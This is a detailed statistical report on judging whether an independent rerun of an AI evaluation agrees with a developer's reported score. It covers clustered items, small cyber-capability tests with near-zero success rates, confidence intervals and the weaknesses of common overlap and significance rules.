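Suppose a developer makes K = 10 attempts at each of n = 40 items and treats the results as 400 independent observations. Miller warns against this, because attempts at the same item are not independent draws from the pool of possible items. Pooling gives a variance of (b + v)/(Kn), where b is the variance between items and v is the average variance between attempts at the same item. For generalized accuracy, the correct variance is (b + v/K)/n, so pooling divides b by an extra factor of 10, even though repeated attempts don't reduce it. For benchmark accuracy, the correct variance is v/(Kn), so pooling wrongly includes b.

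With an average of 30% and a v of 0.08, b is 0.13, and the three methods give the following results.

| What the developer calculates | Standard error with 40 items and 10 attempts each |
|---|---|
| Benchmark accuracy, items fixed | 1.4 points |
| All 400 attempts pooled | 2.3 points |
| Generalized accuracy, items as a sample | 5.9 points |

The pooled figure is therefore less than half the correct value for a claim about similar items, and about 1.6 times the correct value for a claim about these particular items.

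The same mistake is possible with repeated grading. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), language models judged each answer in a set ten times. The ten ratings of an answer agreed so often that they carried only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings. Treating them as ten independent ones would understate the standard error by a median factor of about 2.8.

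### Items that come in families

So far the items have been unrelated, but many tests contain groups of related items. A reading test may ask 15 questions about one passage, and a set of hacking tasks may include five variants of the same weakness. If a model can solve one item in a group, it can probably solve the others, so a second item from the same group provides less information than an item from a different group.

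Miller adapts the clustered standard error, a tool from the social sciences, to this problem. For every pair of items in the same family, the evaluator multiplies the two items' differences from the average score. The product is positive when both items are above the average or both are below. The evaluator sums the products, counting each pair in both orders, divides the sum by n², and adds the result to the usual variance of the score. If the items in a family are unrelated, the products roughly cancel and the variance barely changes. If they always have the same outcome, each family counts as a single observation.

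Miller measured the effect on three tests, using Anthropic's models:

| Test | Questions | Families | Clustered standard error divided by usual one |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading comprehension) | 9,622 | 588 passages | 3.05 |
| MGSM (mathematics in several languages) | 2,500 | 250 problems | 1.88 |
| RACE-H (reading comprehension) | 3,498 | 1,045 passages | 1.10 |

A shortcut called the design effect helps to explain these ratios. The statistician Leslie Kish introduced it in 1965 for surveys that interview people in groups, as *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) recounts. If each family has m items and r is the correlation between the results of two items in the same family, clustering multiplies the variance by

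1 + (m − 1) × r

If a test has 12 families of 5 tasks and a correlation of 0.5 within families, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3. The 60 tasks then carry as much information as 20 unrelated ones, and the standard error grows by a factor of √3, or 1.73. At a score of 30%, it rises from 5.9 to 10.2 percentage points.

Miller's ratios imply a correlation of roughly 0.5 for DROP, 0.3 for MGSM and 0.1 for RACE-H. DROP has the largest ratio because its questions are the most alike within a passage and it has about 16 per passage, compared with three or four in RACE-H. Large families can make the effective sample much smaller even when the correlation is low. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) considers safety tests whose prompts come from a modest number of templates. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so the effective sample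 size is less than a third of the number of prompts.

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) tested the formula on real results. One test used GSM-Symbolic, which generates many versions of a school mathematics problem from one template by changing details such as the numbers. Across repeated draws of 100 problems, the standard deviation of a small model's score was 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 different templates and 9.2 points when they came from 10. The correlation within a template was about 0.74, compared with only about 0.04 among coding tasks from the same software project in SWE-Bench-Verified.

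### When clustering matters for a rerun

Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a plain-language account of Miller's work, recommends clustering standard errors on the unit of randomization, meaning whatever was sampled at random. When someone builds a reading test, that unit is the passage, because each sampled passage brings all its questions with it. When an evaluator reruns the whole test, the passages stay the same and only the model's attempts are drawn again. If those attempts are independent, item effects, including those shared by questions about the same passage, cancel from the difference between the two scores, so no clustering correction is needed.

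Even when related questions are strongly correlated, a standard error that allows for the correlation is too large for judging a rerun on the same questions. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026) describes a test of industrial maintenance advice that generates about 45 questions from each underlying rule. The correlation within a rule is about 0.9, and allowing for it widens the 95% interval from ±1.2 points to ±7.5. The wider interval is right for deciding which model gives better maintenance advice in general. But an evaluator who used it to judge a rerun on the same questions would accept almost any discrepancy below 10 points, although two runs of an unchanged model would differ by far less.

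*Who Gets Named* (2026) found both situations in one data set, in which four models each answered 120 prompts five times. Treating all 2,400 answers as independent would have overstated the information in them almost sixfold, because answers to the same prompt were similar. But using the same prompts for every model made comparisons between the models more precise, so any correction to the intervals for those comparisons should have narrowed them.

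Clustering matters again when the evaluator uses fresh items, because new families are then drawn at random. It also matters, though less, when the evaluator runs only part of the test to save money. Suppose the developer ran all 500 items of a test once, and the evaluator runs a random 40 of them and compares its score with the developer's overall score. With a v of 0.11 and a b of 0.10, the standard error of the discrepancy is 7.3 points, and the choice of items accounts for more than two fifths of the variance. Comparing scores on only the 40 shared items removes the variance due to item choice. But the developer's score is much noisier on 40 items than on 500, so with these values the standard error stays about the same, at 7.4 points.

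The rerun's score also depends on how the evaluator picks the 40 items. Qiu simulated different ways of picking them, using the published results of 129 coding systems on SWE-Bench-Verified, whose tasks come from 12 software projects. The scores had a standard deviation of 7.1 points when the 40 tasks were picked at random, and 9.0 points when 20 tasks came from each of two projects. Picking the projects with equal probability also lowered the average score by 3 to 4 points, because it over-represented tasks from the small projects. An evaluator who chose a few projects for convenience could mistake that shift for a fault in the developer's report.

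The third case is faults shared within a run, which can affect a rerun of the complete test. If five tasks run on the same virtual machine and it crashes, all five fail together, so the attempts are not independent and the design effect applies to the within-item variance. For 12 families of 5 tasks with a v of 0.08, the discrepancy between two single runs has a standard error of 5.2 points if all attempts are independent and 8.9 points if the luck within each family has a correlation of 0.5. A fault that affects a whole run is worse because the entire test then acts as one family. On 500 items, a correlation of 0.02 between all the attempts in a run makes the standard error 3.3 times as large.

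An evaluator can look for such faults by comparing the measured standard deviation of run totals with √(v/n), the value expected if the attempts are independent, where v is estimated from the item-level results. Wang points out that the two figures differ when something random affects many items at once. If the totals vary clearly more than √(v/n), the attempts share some source of random variation. For DeepSWE-preview in the more elaborate harness, the predicted standard deviation is 1.3 to 1.4 points, based on a beta distribution fitted to the share of items it solved at least once in five attempts and the share it solved every time. The measured value was 1.5, so there is no sign of shared faults there. This check cannot detect a fault that affects every run in one laboratory equally.

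Families can also help explain a discrepancy. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) compared models ranked next to each other on MMLU-Pro, a knowledge test with 14 subjects. For most pairs, the item-by-item differences were almost uncorrelated within a subject (median correlation 0.001). Two pairs had design effects of 6.7 and 31.5, because the gap between the models came mainly from particular subjects. Two runs of one model in one setup should show no such pattern. If a rerun loses most of its points in a single subject or family, the evaluator has good reason to check what is different about the setup for those items.

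### Too few families to estimate the correction

Where clustering does matter, the clustered standard error is unreliable if there are few families. It estimates the variance from differences between families, and 12 families give only 12 pieces of information. Cameron, Gelbach and Miller (2007) studied this problem with simulated data in *Bootstrap-Based Improvements for Inference with Clustered Errors*. They found that with 5 to 30 clusters, standard tests designed to have a 5% false alarm rate can have a rate of 10%. They brought the rate back to 5% with a version of the bootstrap, a method that estimates uncertainty by repeatedly redrawing from the observed data. Their version redraws whole clusters and uses the results to calculate a new significance threshold.

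No fixed number of families is known to be enough. MacKinnon (2025), in *When Can We Trust Cluster-Robust Inference?*, explains that the theory guarantees reliable results only when there are very many clusters, and that the number needed depends strongly on other features of the data.

Qiu showed how severe this problem can be in AI evaluation by testing a simple bootstrap that redraws whole families, without the adjusted threshold. On GSM-Symbolic, its 95% intervals contained the true score 97% of the time with 50 templates, 93% with 20 and 85% with 10. On the coding tasks, that rate fell from 91% with eight software projects to 53% with two. With a single project it was zero, because there was no other project to draw.

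He had more success estimating the correlation from other data. For the coding tasks, he used the public results of ten earlier systems and widened the usual intervals by the square root of the design effect. Those intervals contained the true score 94% to 95% of the time on the small selections of projects. Using three earlier systems worked nearly as well as using ten. The method suits a typical system better than an unusual one, because the correlation depends on the model as well as the test.

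Evaluators also have to know which items belong to the same family. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 4,000 models on a public leaderboard and found that items remained related even after allowing for the abilities the benchmarks are supposed to measure. A test's published labels may therefore miss some of the clustering, which is another reason to prefer rerunning exactly the same items when checking a reported score.

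### Error bars without labels

An outside evaluator often has to start from a developer's chart and may not be able to tell which standard error it shows. In *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, Arawjo reviews recent practice and finds that most error bars from AI companies extend one standard error to each side of the score. That range captures the true value only about 68% of the time, but readers tend to treat it as near certain. Many of the error bars have no clear label. The data company Scale AI, for example, reports its averages with a "±" and an unexplained number. The only report he found with clearly labelled 95% intervals comes from METR, an organisation that tests how long a task AI models can complete.

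Anthropic describes some recent error bars as "computed by bootstrap sampling within problems", but Arawjo notes that it is unclear from this whether they show a standard error or a confidence interval, or at what level. Taken literally, the phrase suggests that Anthropic resamples the attempts at each problem and keeps the problems fixed. Such bars would reflect only within-item variance, so they would be the right kind for judging a rerun but too narrow for a claim about general ability.

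An evaluator can misread both which accuracy an error bar describes and whether it shows one standard error or a 95% interval, and the two mistakes compound. In the example with 40 items and 10 attempts at each, a bar of one standard error for benchmark accuracy extends 1.4 points to each side of the score, while a 95% interval for generalized accuracy extends 11.5 points. Both correctly describe the same 400 attempts, but an evaluator who mistook the second for the first would set the threshold for a suspicious discrepancy about eight times too high.

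With one attempt per item, an evaluator can often tell what an error bar means by checking whether it matches √(P(1 − P)/n) or 1.96 times that value. This check doesn't work with repeated attempts, because the standard error then depends on v. Miller suggests that developers print the numbers of items and families next to each score and its standard error. For a rerun, they would also need to publish the number of attempts and successes on each item, so that an evaluator can calculate v and every standard error in this section.

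## What can be said when the test set is tiny or the score is near zero?

Confidence intervals built from the previous section's standard errors rely on a bell-curve approximation, which breaks down when there are few attempts or the model almost never succeeds. Tests for dangerous capabilities, such as breaking into a company's network, often have both problems.

### How small the tests are

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures hacking ability partly on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to attack step by step. One range, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then completed it in 2 of 10, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't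 far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5 and 6 of 10 for a newer version of Mythos Preview. Evaluators stop at ten attempts partly because of cost, since a single attempt may use up to 100 million tokens.

Other tests have more items but are still small:

| Test | Items | Attempts or results |
|---|---|---|
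| The Last Ones (network attack) | 1 | 10 attempts per model |
| AISI's cyber tasks that take an expert eight hours or more | 6 | Mythos Preview solved all six every time |
| ExploitBench (attacks on browser software) | 41 | Kimi K3 gained full control in 0 of 41 |
| AISI's shorter cyber tasks, in one comparison | 70 | 5 attempts per item |
| MLE-bench (machine-learning competitions) | 75 | |

The ExploitBench result comes from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), which tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 jointly with AISI. Kimi K3 also completed The Last Ones in 1 of 10 attempts, while the best models in earlier tests managed 6 and 7.

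A cyber range is a single item with ten attempts, so there is no between-item variance to consider. If the attempts are independent, the number of successes follows the binomial distribution exactly, and the methods below suit it well. Between-item variance does matter for the six long tasks. Mythos Preview's perfect record leaves little doubt about those six, but more attempts at them would not show how well it does on other long tasks. If the six are a random sample of long tasks, the data are still compatible with a success rate as low as 61% on such tasks in general (0.61⁶ is about 5%).

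### Why the usual interval fails

With no successes, the simple formula gives a standard error of zero, so the 95% interval for 0 of 10 runs from 0% to 0%. This wrongly implies that ten failures prove the model can never succeed. For 1 of 10, the interval runs from −8.6% to 28.6%, which includes impossible negative scores.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, measured how often such intervals miss the true success rate. The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies using the bell curve for large samples. They drew 100 true success rates evenly between 0 and 1 and, for each rate, simulated 200 data sets each of 3, 10, 30 and 100 items. They then calculated coverage, the share of intervals that contained the true rate.

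At 100 items, the nominal 95% intervals covered the true value 92.5% of the time, and the shortfall was larger on smaller tests. An exact calculation for the same set-up with 10 items gives a coverage of about 77%. Coverage is even lower for models that rarely succeed. If the true rate is 5%, ten attempts all fail 60% of the time, and the interval then contains only zero and misses the true rate. The bootstrap fails in the same way, because resampling ten failures produces only failures.

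Bowyer and colleagues agree that the approximation works when its assumptions hold, but argue that the alternatives are about as easy to use and do no worse on large tests. They decline to name a sample size that is always sufficient, because the number needed depends on the context.

The approximation is adequate when there are plenty of both successes and failures. For 300 successes in 1,000 attempts, it gives an interval of 27.2% to 32.8%, while the more accurate Wilson interval, described below, is 27.2% to 32.9%. For 12 successes in 40 attempts, the two intervals are 15.8% to 44.2% and 18.1% to 45.4%, a difference that will rarely change a verdict. But for 5 successes in 1,000 attempts, they are 0.1% to 0.9% and 0.2% to 1.2%, so a large number of attempts does not by itself make the approximation adequate.

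### Three intervals that work better

The Wilson interval still uses a bell curve, but it calculates a separate standard error for each candidate success rate. It keeps every candidate that lies within 1.96 of its own standard errors of the observed rate. After 0 of 10, a candidate rate of 25% has a standard error of 13.7 points, so the observed zero is 1.8 standard errors away and the candidate stays. A rate of 30% is 2.1 standard errors away and drops out. If p̂ is the observed rate, N is the number of attempts and z is 1.96, the limits are

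(p̂ + z²/2N ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/N + z²/4N²)) / (1 + z²/N)

The Clopper-Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities. Its upper limit is the rate at which a result at or below the observed one would have a 2.5% probability, and its lower limit is the rate at which a result at or above the observed one would have that probability. This guarantees at least 95% coverage, but the interval is usually wider than necessary.

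The third option is Bayesian. An evaluator starts with a prior, a distribution that describes how plausible each success rate is before the test, and updates it with the results to get a posterior distribution. If the prior treats every rate from 0 to 1 as equally plausible, the posterior after s successes and f failures is a beta distribution with parameters 1 + s and 1 + f. The middle 95% of the posterior is a credible interval, which contains the true rate with 95% probability if the prior is right.

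| Result | Simple formula | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson | Beta posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 27.8% | 0% to 30.8% | 0.2% to 28.5% |
| 1 of 10 | −8.6% to 28.6% | 1.8% to 40.4% | 0.3% to 44.5% | 2.3% to 41.3% |
| 3 of 10 | 1.6% to 58.4% | 10.8% to 60.3% | 6.7% to 65.2% | 10.9% to 61.0% |
| 6 of 10 | 29.6% to 90.4% | 31.3% to 83.2% | 26.2% to 87.8% | 30.8% to 83.3% |

Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson or the Bayesian interval for a single score. Their main simulation favours the Bayesian interval because the simulation draws the true rates from the same uniform distribution that the prior assumes, which guarantees the right average coverage. They therefore repeated the simulation with other distributions and with fixed rates. When the prior did not match, the Bayesian intervals tended to be too wide, but this problem shrank quickly with more data, and the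 intervals generally did no worse than the simple formula.

The beta interval always excludes zero because it cuts 2.5% of the probability off each end, and this matters for dangerous capabilities. After 0 successes in 10 trials, the interval starts at 0.2%, so if the true rate is 0.1%, the interval will nearly always miss it. When there are no successes, a one-sided upper bound is better.

### A reported score of 0 of 10

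Suppose a developer reports that a model failed all ten attempts at a cyber range. The one-sided 95% upper bound on the model's true success rate is the rate p at which ten straight failures would have a 5% probability. Solving (1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 26%.

The rule of three approximates this calculation by putting the upper bound at about 3/N after N failures and no successes. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and, for small p, the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p. With 10 attempts it gives 30%, which is a little too high. For Kimi K3's 0 of 41 it gives 7.3%, and the exact figure is 7.0%. The exact bound still holds when some items are harder than others, because for a given average success rate, failing every item is most likely when all items are equally hard.

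A bound of 26% still allows for serious risk. At that rate, an attacker who can try ten times has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. A success in the rerun would also be unsurprising. Starting from the even prior, there is a 48% chance of at least one success in ten new attempts.

An evaluator can compare the rerun with the report using Fisher's exact test. The test takes the total number of successes in both runs as given and computes the probability that chance would divide them at least this unevenly. Suppose the report has 0 successes in 10 attempts and the rerun has 4 in 10. The probability that all 4 successes land in the rerun is 210/4,845, or 4.3%. Counting the equally extreme case in which all 4 land in the report gives a two-sided p-value of 0.087. With 5 successes in the rerun, the p-value is 0.033. The rerun therefore needs at least 5 successes in 10 to differ significantly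 from 0 of 10 at the 5% level.

| True success rate | Chance that ten attempts all fail | Chance that a rerun has fewer than 5 successes |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 99.8% |
| 20% | 11% | 97% |
| 30% | 3% | 85% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 38% |

If the model's true success rate in the rerun is 20%, the evaluator will miss the difference from the reported zero 97% of the time. If the true rate is 30%, the evaluator will miss it 85% of the time. The true rate has to be about 58% for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

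If the rerun also scores 0 of 10, the comparison is still inconclusive under a tolerance of plus or minus 5 points. The 95% interval for the difference between the two scores runs from −28 to +28 points when it is built from their Wilson intervals, using a method of Newcombe's that Bowyer and colleagues mention.

On The Last Ones, the first version of Mythos Preview completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts and a newer version in 6 of 10. Fisher's test gives a p-value of 0.37 for this difference. AISI knew that it had received a new version, which was also the first model to complete a second range, Cooling Tower. An evaluator who hadn't been told about the new version and had only the two counts could not have detected the change.

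### Getting more out of ten attempts

Fisher's test produces false alarms less often than its nominal 5% rate. If both runs have a true success rate of 10%, it produces one only about 0.1% of the time. Bowyer and colleagues explain that the test matches a Bayesian analysis with extreme priors, which start by assuming that one model is perfect and the other always fails. Fisher's test is even more conservative on a benchmark with many items, because it doesn't account for both runs using the same items. If one run scores 12 out of 40 and the other scores 7, it gives a p-value of 0.29, compared with 0.18 from the simple formula.

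They recommend a Bayesian interval for the difference instead. With uniform priors, if the reported score is 0 of 10 and the rerun scores 4 of 10, the probability that the rerun's true rate is lower is 1.8%. This is below 2.5%, so the 95% interval for the difference excludes zero. The rule therefore flags 4 of 10 as well as 5 of 10, and its false alarm rate when both true rates are 10% is still only about 1%. But it would miss a true rerun rate of 20% in 88% of reruns and a rate of 30% in 65%, so a better test recovers only a little of the statistical power lost to the small sample.

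When complete successes are too rare to compare, a rerun can compare partial progress, which can provide more information than another statistical formula. On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 succeeded in 1 of 10 attempts and another model in 6 of 10, which gives a Fisher p-value of 0.057, just short of significance. CAISI also counted steps. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the most capable US models reached 28.5. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 never gained full control, but it scored 32% when intermediate milestones counted. The evaluator should treat each attempt's step count as one observation, because a model that gets stuck on one step loses all the later ones.

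### Borrowing strength from other items

Another way to cope with few attempts per item is to analyse all the items together. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework from AISI for doing this, intended partly for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points. The framework uses hierarchical Bayesian models. These resemble the mixed model that Keller and colleagues recommend, but they add a prior for every unknown quantity and can have several layers, such as items within subjects and subjects within a test.

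In a simple version, each item has its own success rate, and these rates come from a shared distribution whose centre and spread the model estimates from all the data. An item with 0 successes in 5 attempts then gets an estimate above zero if similar items often succeed. This partial pooling pulls the estimates together more strongly when the items appear more alike, and it moves the estimates for items with few attempts the most. For a rerun, an evaluator can add a term for which laboratory ran the test, and the posterior for that term describes the discrepancy.

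Wang found that success rates cluster near 0 and 1, and the shared distribution has to allow for this. Luettgau and colleagues saw the same pattern when they ran four models on GAIA, a set of 165 tasks for agents, with about ten attempts per task. So they also used a beta distribution.

Critics object that with so little data, the prior determines the verdict. The next table shows how much the choice of prior can matter, giving the 95% upper bound on the success rate after no successes under three priors.

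| Prior | Upper bound after 0 of 10 | Upper bound after 0 of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| All rates equally plausible | 24% | 2.9% |
| Around 5%, with the weight of 20 attempts | 10% | 2.5% |
| Around 30%, with the weight of 20 attempts | 33% | 8.6% |

Ten failures are enough to conclude that the rate is below 25% under the first two priors, but not under the third. After 100 failures, the conclusion holds under all three.

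Luettgau and colleagues reply that a prior is at least an explicit assumption, which other researchers can criticise. They recommend mildly informative priors and checking what each prior implies before data are collected. This is reasonable, but a prior that is mild for one test may not be mild for another. In one of their examples, the prior for overall performance is a bell curve on the log-odds scale, centred on 50% with a standard deviation of 1, which puts 95% of its weight between 12% and 88%. This does no harm in that example, which has about 8,000 answers. On a cyber range, though, a success rate of 1% would be 4.6 standard deviations from the centre, so the prior would nearly rule out the result that a developer hopes to show. An evaluator should therefore report the verdict under several priors, including one that favours the developer and one that does not, and treat the rerun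 as inconclusive if the verdict changes.

A hierarchical model also needs related results to borrow from. AISI had only two cyber ranges in May, so a hierarchical model of a single range would have to use results from other AI models or other kinds of task, and assume how similar they are.

One of the framework's rules is unsuitable for reruns because it makes agreement easier to establish when the rerun is smaller. Luettgau and colleagues treat two models as equivalent if the narrower of their two 95% intervals lies entirely inside the wider one. Suppose a developer reports 300 out of 1,000 and an evaluator gets 3 out of 10. The developer's interval of 27% to 33% lies inside the evaluator's interval of 11% to 61%, so the scores would count as equivalent, even though the evaluator's result is also compatible with a rate twice as high as the reported one.

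AISI has since built a related method into optstop, a tool that ends an evaluation early once its estimates are precise enough. AISI's *Optimal stopping* warns that stopping early is most dangerous when successes are rare, because a single success can be what the test is meant to find. The tool therefore requires more data when the estimated success rate is below 1%.

### Agreement on a score and agreement on a threshold

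Many safety decisions depend on whether a model's success rate exceeds a threshold, which is a separate question from whether two scores agree. Luettgau and colleagues use 25% as an example threshold and point out that nobody would consider 24.9% harmless and 25.1% dangerous. Small tests make the problem worse because, with ten attempts, the score can only change in steps of 10 percentage points.

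The two figures for GPT-5.5 on The Last Ones, 2 of 10 and 3 of 10, differ by a single success, and Fisher's test gives a p-value of 1. With a threshold of 25%, however, they would fall on opposite sides. The reverse is also possible. If a developer reports 10 successes in 1,000 attempts and an evaluator finds 80, the discrepancy is 7 points, with an interval from 5.2 to 8.8. With a tolerance band of plus or minus 5 points, the rerun contradicts the report. Yet the one-sided 95% upper bounds are 1.7% and just under 10%, so both runs show that the rate is below 25%. (Evaluators who worry mainly about understated danger may also want a tolerance band that is narrower on one side.)

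To judge whether the success rate is below a threshold such as 25%, an evaluator can pool the two runs and calculate a one-sided upper bound. Suppose the report is 0 of 10 and the rerun is 1 of 10. Neither run alone is enough to show that the rate is below 25%, because their upper bounds are 26% and 39%. Pooled, they give 1 success in 20 attempts and an upper bound of 22%, which is below the threshold. If the runs are instead 2 of 10 and 3 of 10, the pooled one-sided lower and upper bounds are 10% and 46%, so even 20 attempts are too few to tell whether the rate is above or below 25%.

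Pooling is valid only if both runs measure the same success rate. The evaluator needs records showing that the two setups match, and should decide to pool before seeing the results. The developer must have reported all its attempts, not just a favourable set. The two Mythos Preview results, for example, should not be pooled because they come from different versions.

A non-significant Fisher test does not justify pooling the two runs. A reported 0 of 10 and a rerun of 4 of 10 pass the test with a p-value of 0.087. The upper bound is 40% for the pooled runs and 70% for the rerun alone, so if the threshold were 50%, the decision to pool would determine whether the model counted as safe. When there is any real doubt about the setup, the cautious choice is to calculate a bound for each run separately and use the higher one.

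Even a valid bound applies only to the conditions of the test. AISI limits its shorter cyber tasks to 2.5 million tokens per attempt so that results stay comparable over time. Under that limit, GPT-5.5 succeeded every time on five of the six longest tasks but not on the sixth. Without the limit, it solved the sixth on every attempt, a result that no interval calculated from the limited attempts would have allowed for.

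## Is it enough that the intervals overlap or that the difference is not significant?

People comparing two scores mostly check whether the two confidence intervals overlap, whether the rerun's score lies inside the reported interval, whether the difference is statistically significant, or whether the rerun's score lies inside a prediction interval (the range where the score from a repeat evaluation should fall). None of these four quick rules can confirm a report, because two scores can satisfy any of them just because the data are noisy. The rules also have different false alarm rates.

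The table shows how often a rerun passes each rule on a test with one attempt per item, first when nothing has changed and then when the model's true success rate has dropped from 30% to 17.5%. The pass rates are based on a bell-curve approximation and the simple standard error, which treats all items as equally hard.

| Rule | Passes if nothing has changed | Passes after the drop, 40 items | Passes after the drop, 200 items | 12 against 7 |
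|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 95% intervals overlap | 99.4% | 92% | 42% | Passes |
| The rerun is inside the reported 95% interval | 83% | 57% | 7% | Fails |
| The difference is not significant at 5% | 95% | 74% | 16% | Passes |
| The rerun is inside the 95% prediction interval | 95% | 79% | 20% | Passes |

On 40 items, every rule passes most of the bad reruns. The one failure in the last column also depends on which interval is used. The developer's Wilson interval starts at 18.1% and just excludes the rerun's 17.5%, but the simple interval starts at 15.8% and includes it.

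For 12 against 7, the choice of standard error matters more than the choice of rule. If the items are treated as fixed and the within-item variance is 0.08, the intervals are 21.2% to 38.8% and 8.7% to 26.3%. They still overlap, but the rerun now fails the other three rules. For example, the prediction interval starts at 17.6%, just above the rerun's score of 17.5%.

### Overlapping intervals

Two 95% intervals overlap whenever the scores differ by less than 1.96 × (s₁ + s₂), where s₁ and s₂ are the standard errors of the two scores. The standard error of the difference is √(s₁² + s₂²), which is smaller than s₁ + s₂, so the intervals can overlap even when the difference is significant at the 5% level. If both standard errors equal s, the intervals just touch when the scores are 3.92s apart. The standard error of the difference is then 1.41s, so z is 2.77 and the p-value is about 0.006. Arawjo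 gives the same figure in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*.

An evaluator who waits for the intervals to separate therefore uses a false alarm rate of 0.6% instead of 5%, and so misses many real differences. If the evaluator's run had solved only 3 of the 40 items, its Wilson interval would extend to 19.9% and still overlap the developer's, even though the simple formula gives a p-value of 0.007 for 12 solved items against 3.

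The false alarm rate also changes when one score is more precise than the other. It is about 2% if the developer made 1,000 attempts and the evaluator 40, and it approaches 5% as the gap in precision grows.

Cumming (2006), in *Understanding Replication*, calculates that bars showing one standard error to each side fail to overlap about 16% of the time when two experiments are identical. Checking whether bars overlap can therefore have a false alarm rate of 0.6% or 16%, depending on what the bars show, and AI companies often leave them unlabelled. Anyone who wants to judge by eye could plot 83% intervals, which just touch at a p-value of 0.05 when the standard errors are equal.

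If two correctly calculated 95% intervals do not overlap, chance is a poor explanation for the gap between the scores, but an evaluator learns very little from intervals that do overlap.

### A rerun inside the reported interval

A 95% confidence interval is built to contain the true value, and it will contain the result of a rerun less than 95% of the time because the rerun has random error of its own. The interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side, which is only 1.39 standard deviations of the difference between two equally precise runs, so an exact repeat lands inside it 83.4% of the time. Cumming reports a survey in which most of the responding authors from leading journals in psychology, behavioural neuroscience and medicine seemed to believe the figure was 95%. An evaluator who expects the rerun to fall inside the reported interval will therefore flag about one sound report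 in six.

The 83.4% is an average, and intervals vary widely in the share of repeats they capture. Cumming describes an analysis by Cumming and Maillardet in which the median interval captures 89.6% of repeats. The average is lower because some intervals lie far from the true value. If a developer's only run scored two standard errors above the true value by luck, an honest rerun will land inside the reported interval only about 48% of the time.

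The rate drops further if the rerun is less precise than the report. On the 40-item test with a within-item variance of 0.08, a developer who makes ten attempts per item gets an interval of ±2.8 points for benchmark accuracy. If the developer publishes that interval, the score of an evaluator who makes one attempt per item will fall inside it only 45% of the time, even if nothing has changed.

Published intervals that allow for the choice of items have the opposite effect, because they are too wide for a same-setup rerun. With one attempt per item on each side, the share of honest reruns that land inside depends on how much of the variance lies within items:

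| Within-item variance as a share of the total | Honest reruns inside the published 95% interval |
|---|---|
| All of it | 83% |
| Half (Wang's rule of thumb) | 95% |
| 38% (v = 0.08 at a score of 30%) | 98% |
| 10% | Nearly 100% |

If success rates follow Wang's pattern, the common misreading of the interval gives the right answer by accident. But that reading becomes far too lenient with more attempts per item. If both sides make ten attempts per item and v is 0.08, the interval for generalized accuracy is ±11.5 points, while the standard error of the discrepancy is 2.0 points. A true drop of 10 points would still pass about 78% of the time, even though it is five times that standard error.

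The verdict can also depend on whose interval the evaluator uses. The evaluator's score of 7 out of 40 (17.5%) has a Wilson interval of 8.7% to 32.0%, which contains the developer's 30%, but the developer's interval does not contain 17.5%.

### No significant difference

The difference test avoids this problem because it divides the discrepancy by a standard error that accounts for random variation in both runs. If the standard error is right, a sound report passes 95% of the time, whatever the sizes of the two runs. But a false report is more likely to pass when the rerun is small.

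Suppose a developer reports 30% from 1,000 attempts, and the true rate in the rerun is 17.5%. With 20 attempts, the evaluator will find no significant difference about 70% of the time. With 40 attempts this falls to about 48%, and with 200 to about 2%. An evaluator who wanted to report agreement could therefore do so most of the time by running only 20 attempts.

Hedges and Schauer (2019) show in *More Than One Replication Study Is Needed for Unambiguous Tests of Replication* that the problem remains even when both studies are large enough for their original purpose. Suppose two equally precise studies each have an 80% chance of detecting an effect. If the effect is present in one study and absent in the other, a test of the difference between them has only about a 51% chance of detecting that difference, because it includes the noise of both studies. To get about 80% power for the difference,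 each study needs about 98% power on its own. Hedges and Schauer conclude that a single replication usually cannot settle whether a result has replicated.

They also distinguish exact replication, in which the true results are identical, from approximate replication, in which the true results differ by a negligible amount. One definition of "negligible", which they take from particle physics, is a Q of up to 1.25 when there are two studies, where Q is the square of the discrepancy divided by its standard error. The Q for 12 against 7 is 1.76, so the rerun would fail this standard even though the difference is not significant.

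Hedges and Schauer calculate that the physicists' limit corresponds to a true discrepancy of half a standard error. That would be 4.7 percentage points on the 40-item test but 0.9 on a 1,000-item test with the same percentages. This is a drawback for AI scores, because running a smaller test does not increase the amount of disagreement that a regulator or customer can accept. A tolerance band in percentage points avoids this problem.

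P-values are themselves unstable from one repeat to the next. In one of Cumming's examples, an experiment has a one-tailed p-value of 0.067. If its estimate is exactly right, a 95% prediction interval for the next p-value runs from 0 to 0.56, however large the experiment is. Two evaluators could therefore rerun one report in the same way and obtain very different p-values without disagreeing about anything. (Comparing outcomes item by item, for example with McNemar's test, can give more power than comparing totals.)

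### Prediction intervals

A prediction interval extends 1.96 × √(s₁² + s₂²) to each side of the reported score. The evaluator must calculate s₂, the standard error of the rerun, before seeing its result, and so assumes that the reported success rate is correct. For a reported score of 12 out of 40 and a rerun of the same size, the simple standard errors give an interval of 9.9% to 50.1%, or between 4 and 20 items solved, and the evaluator's 7 is well inside that range.

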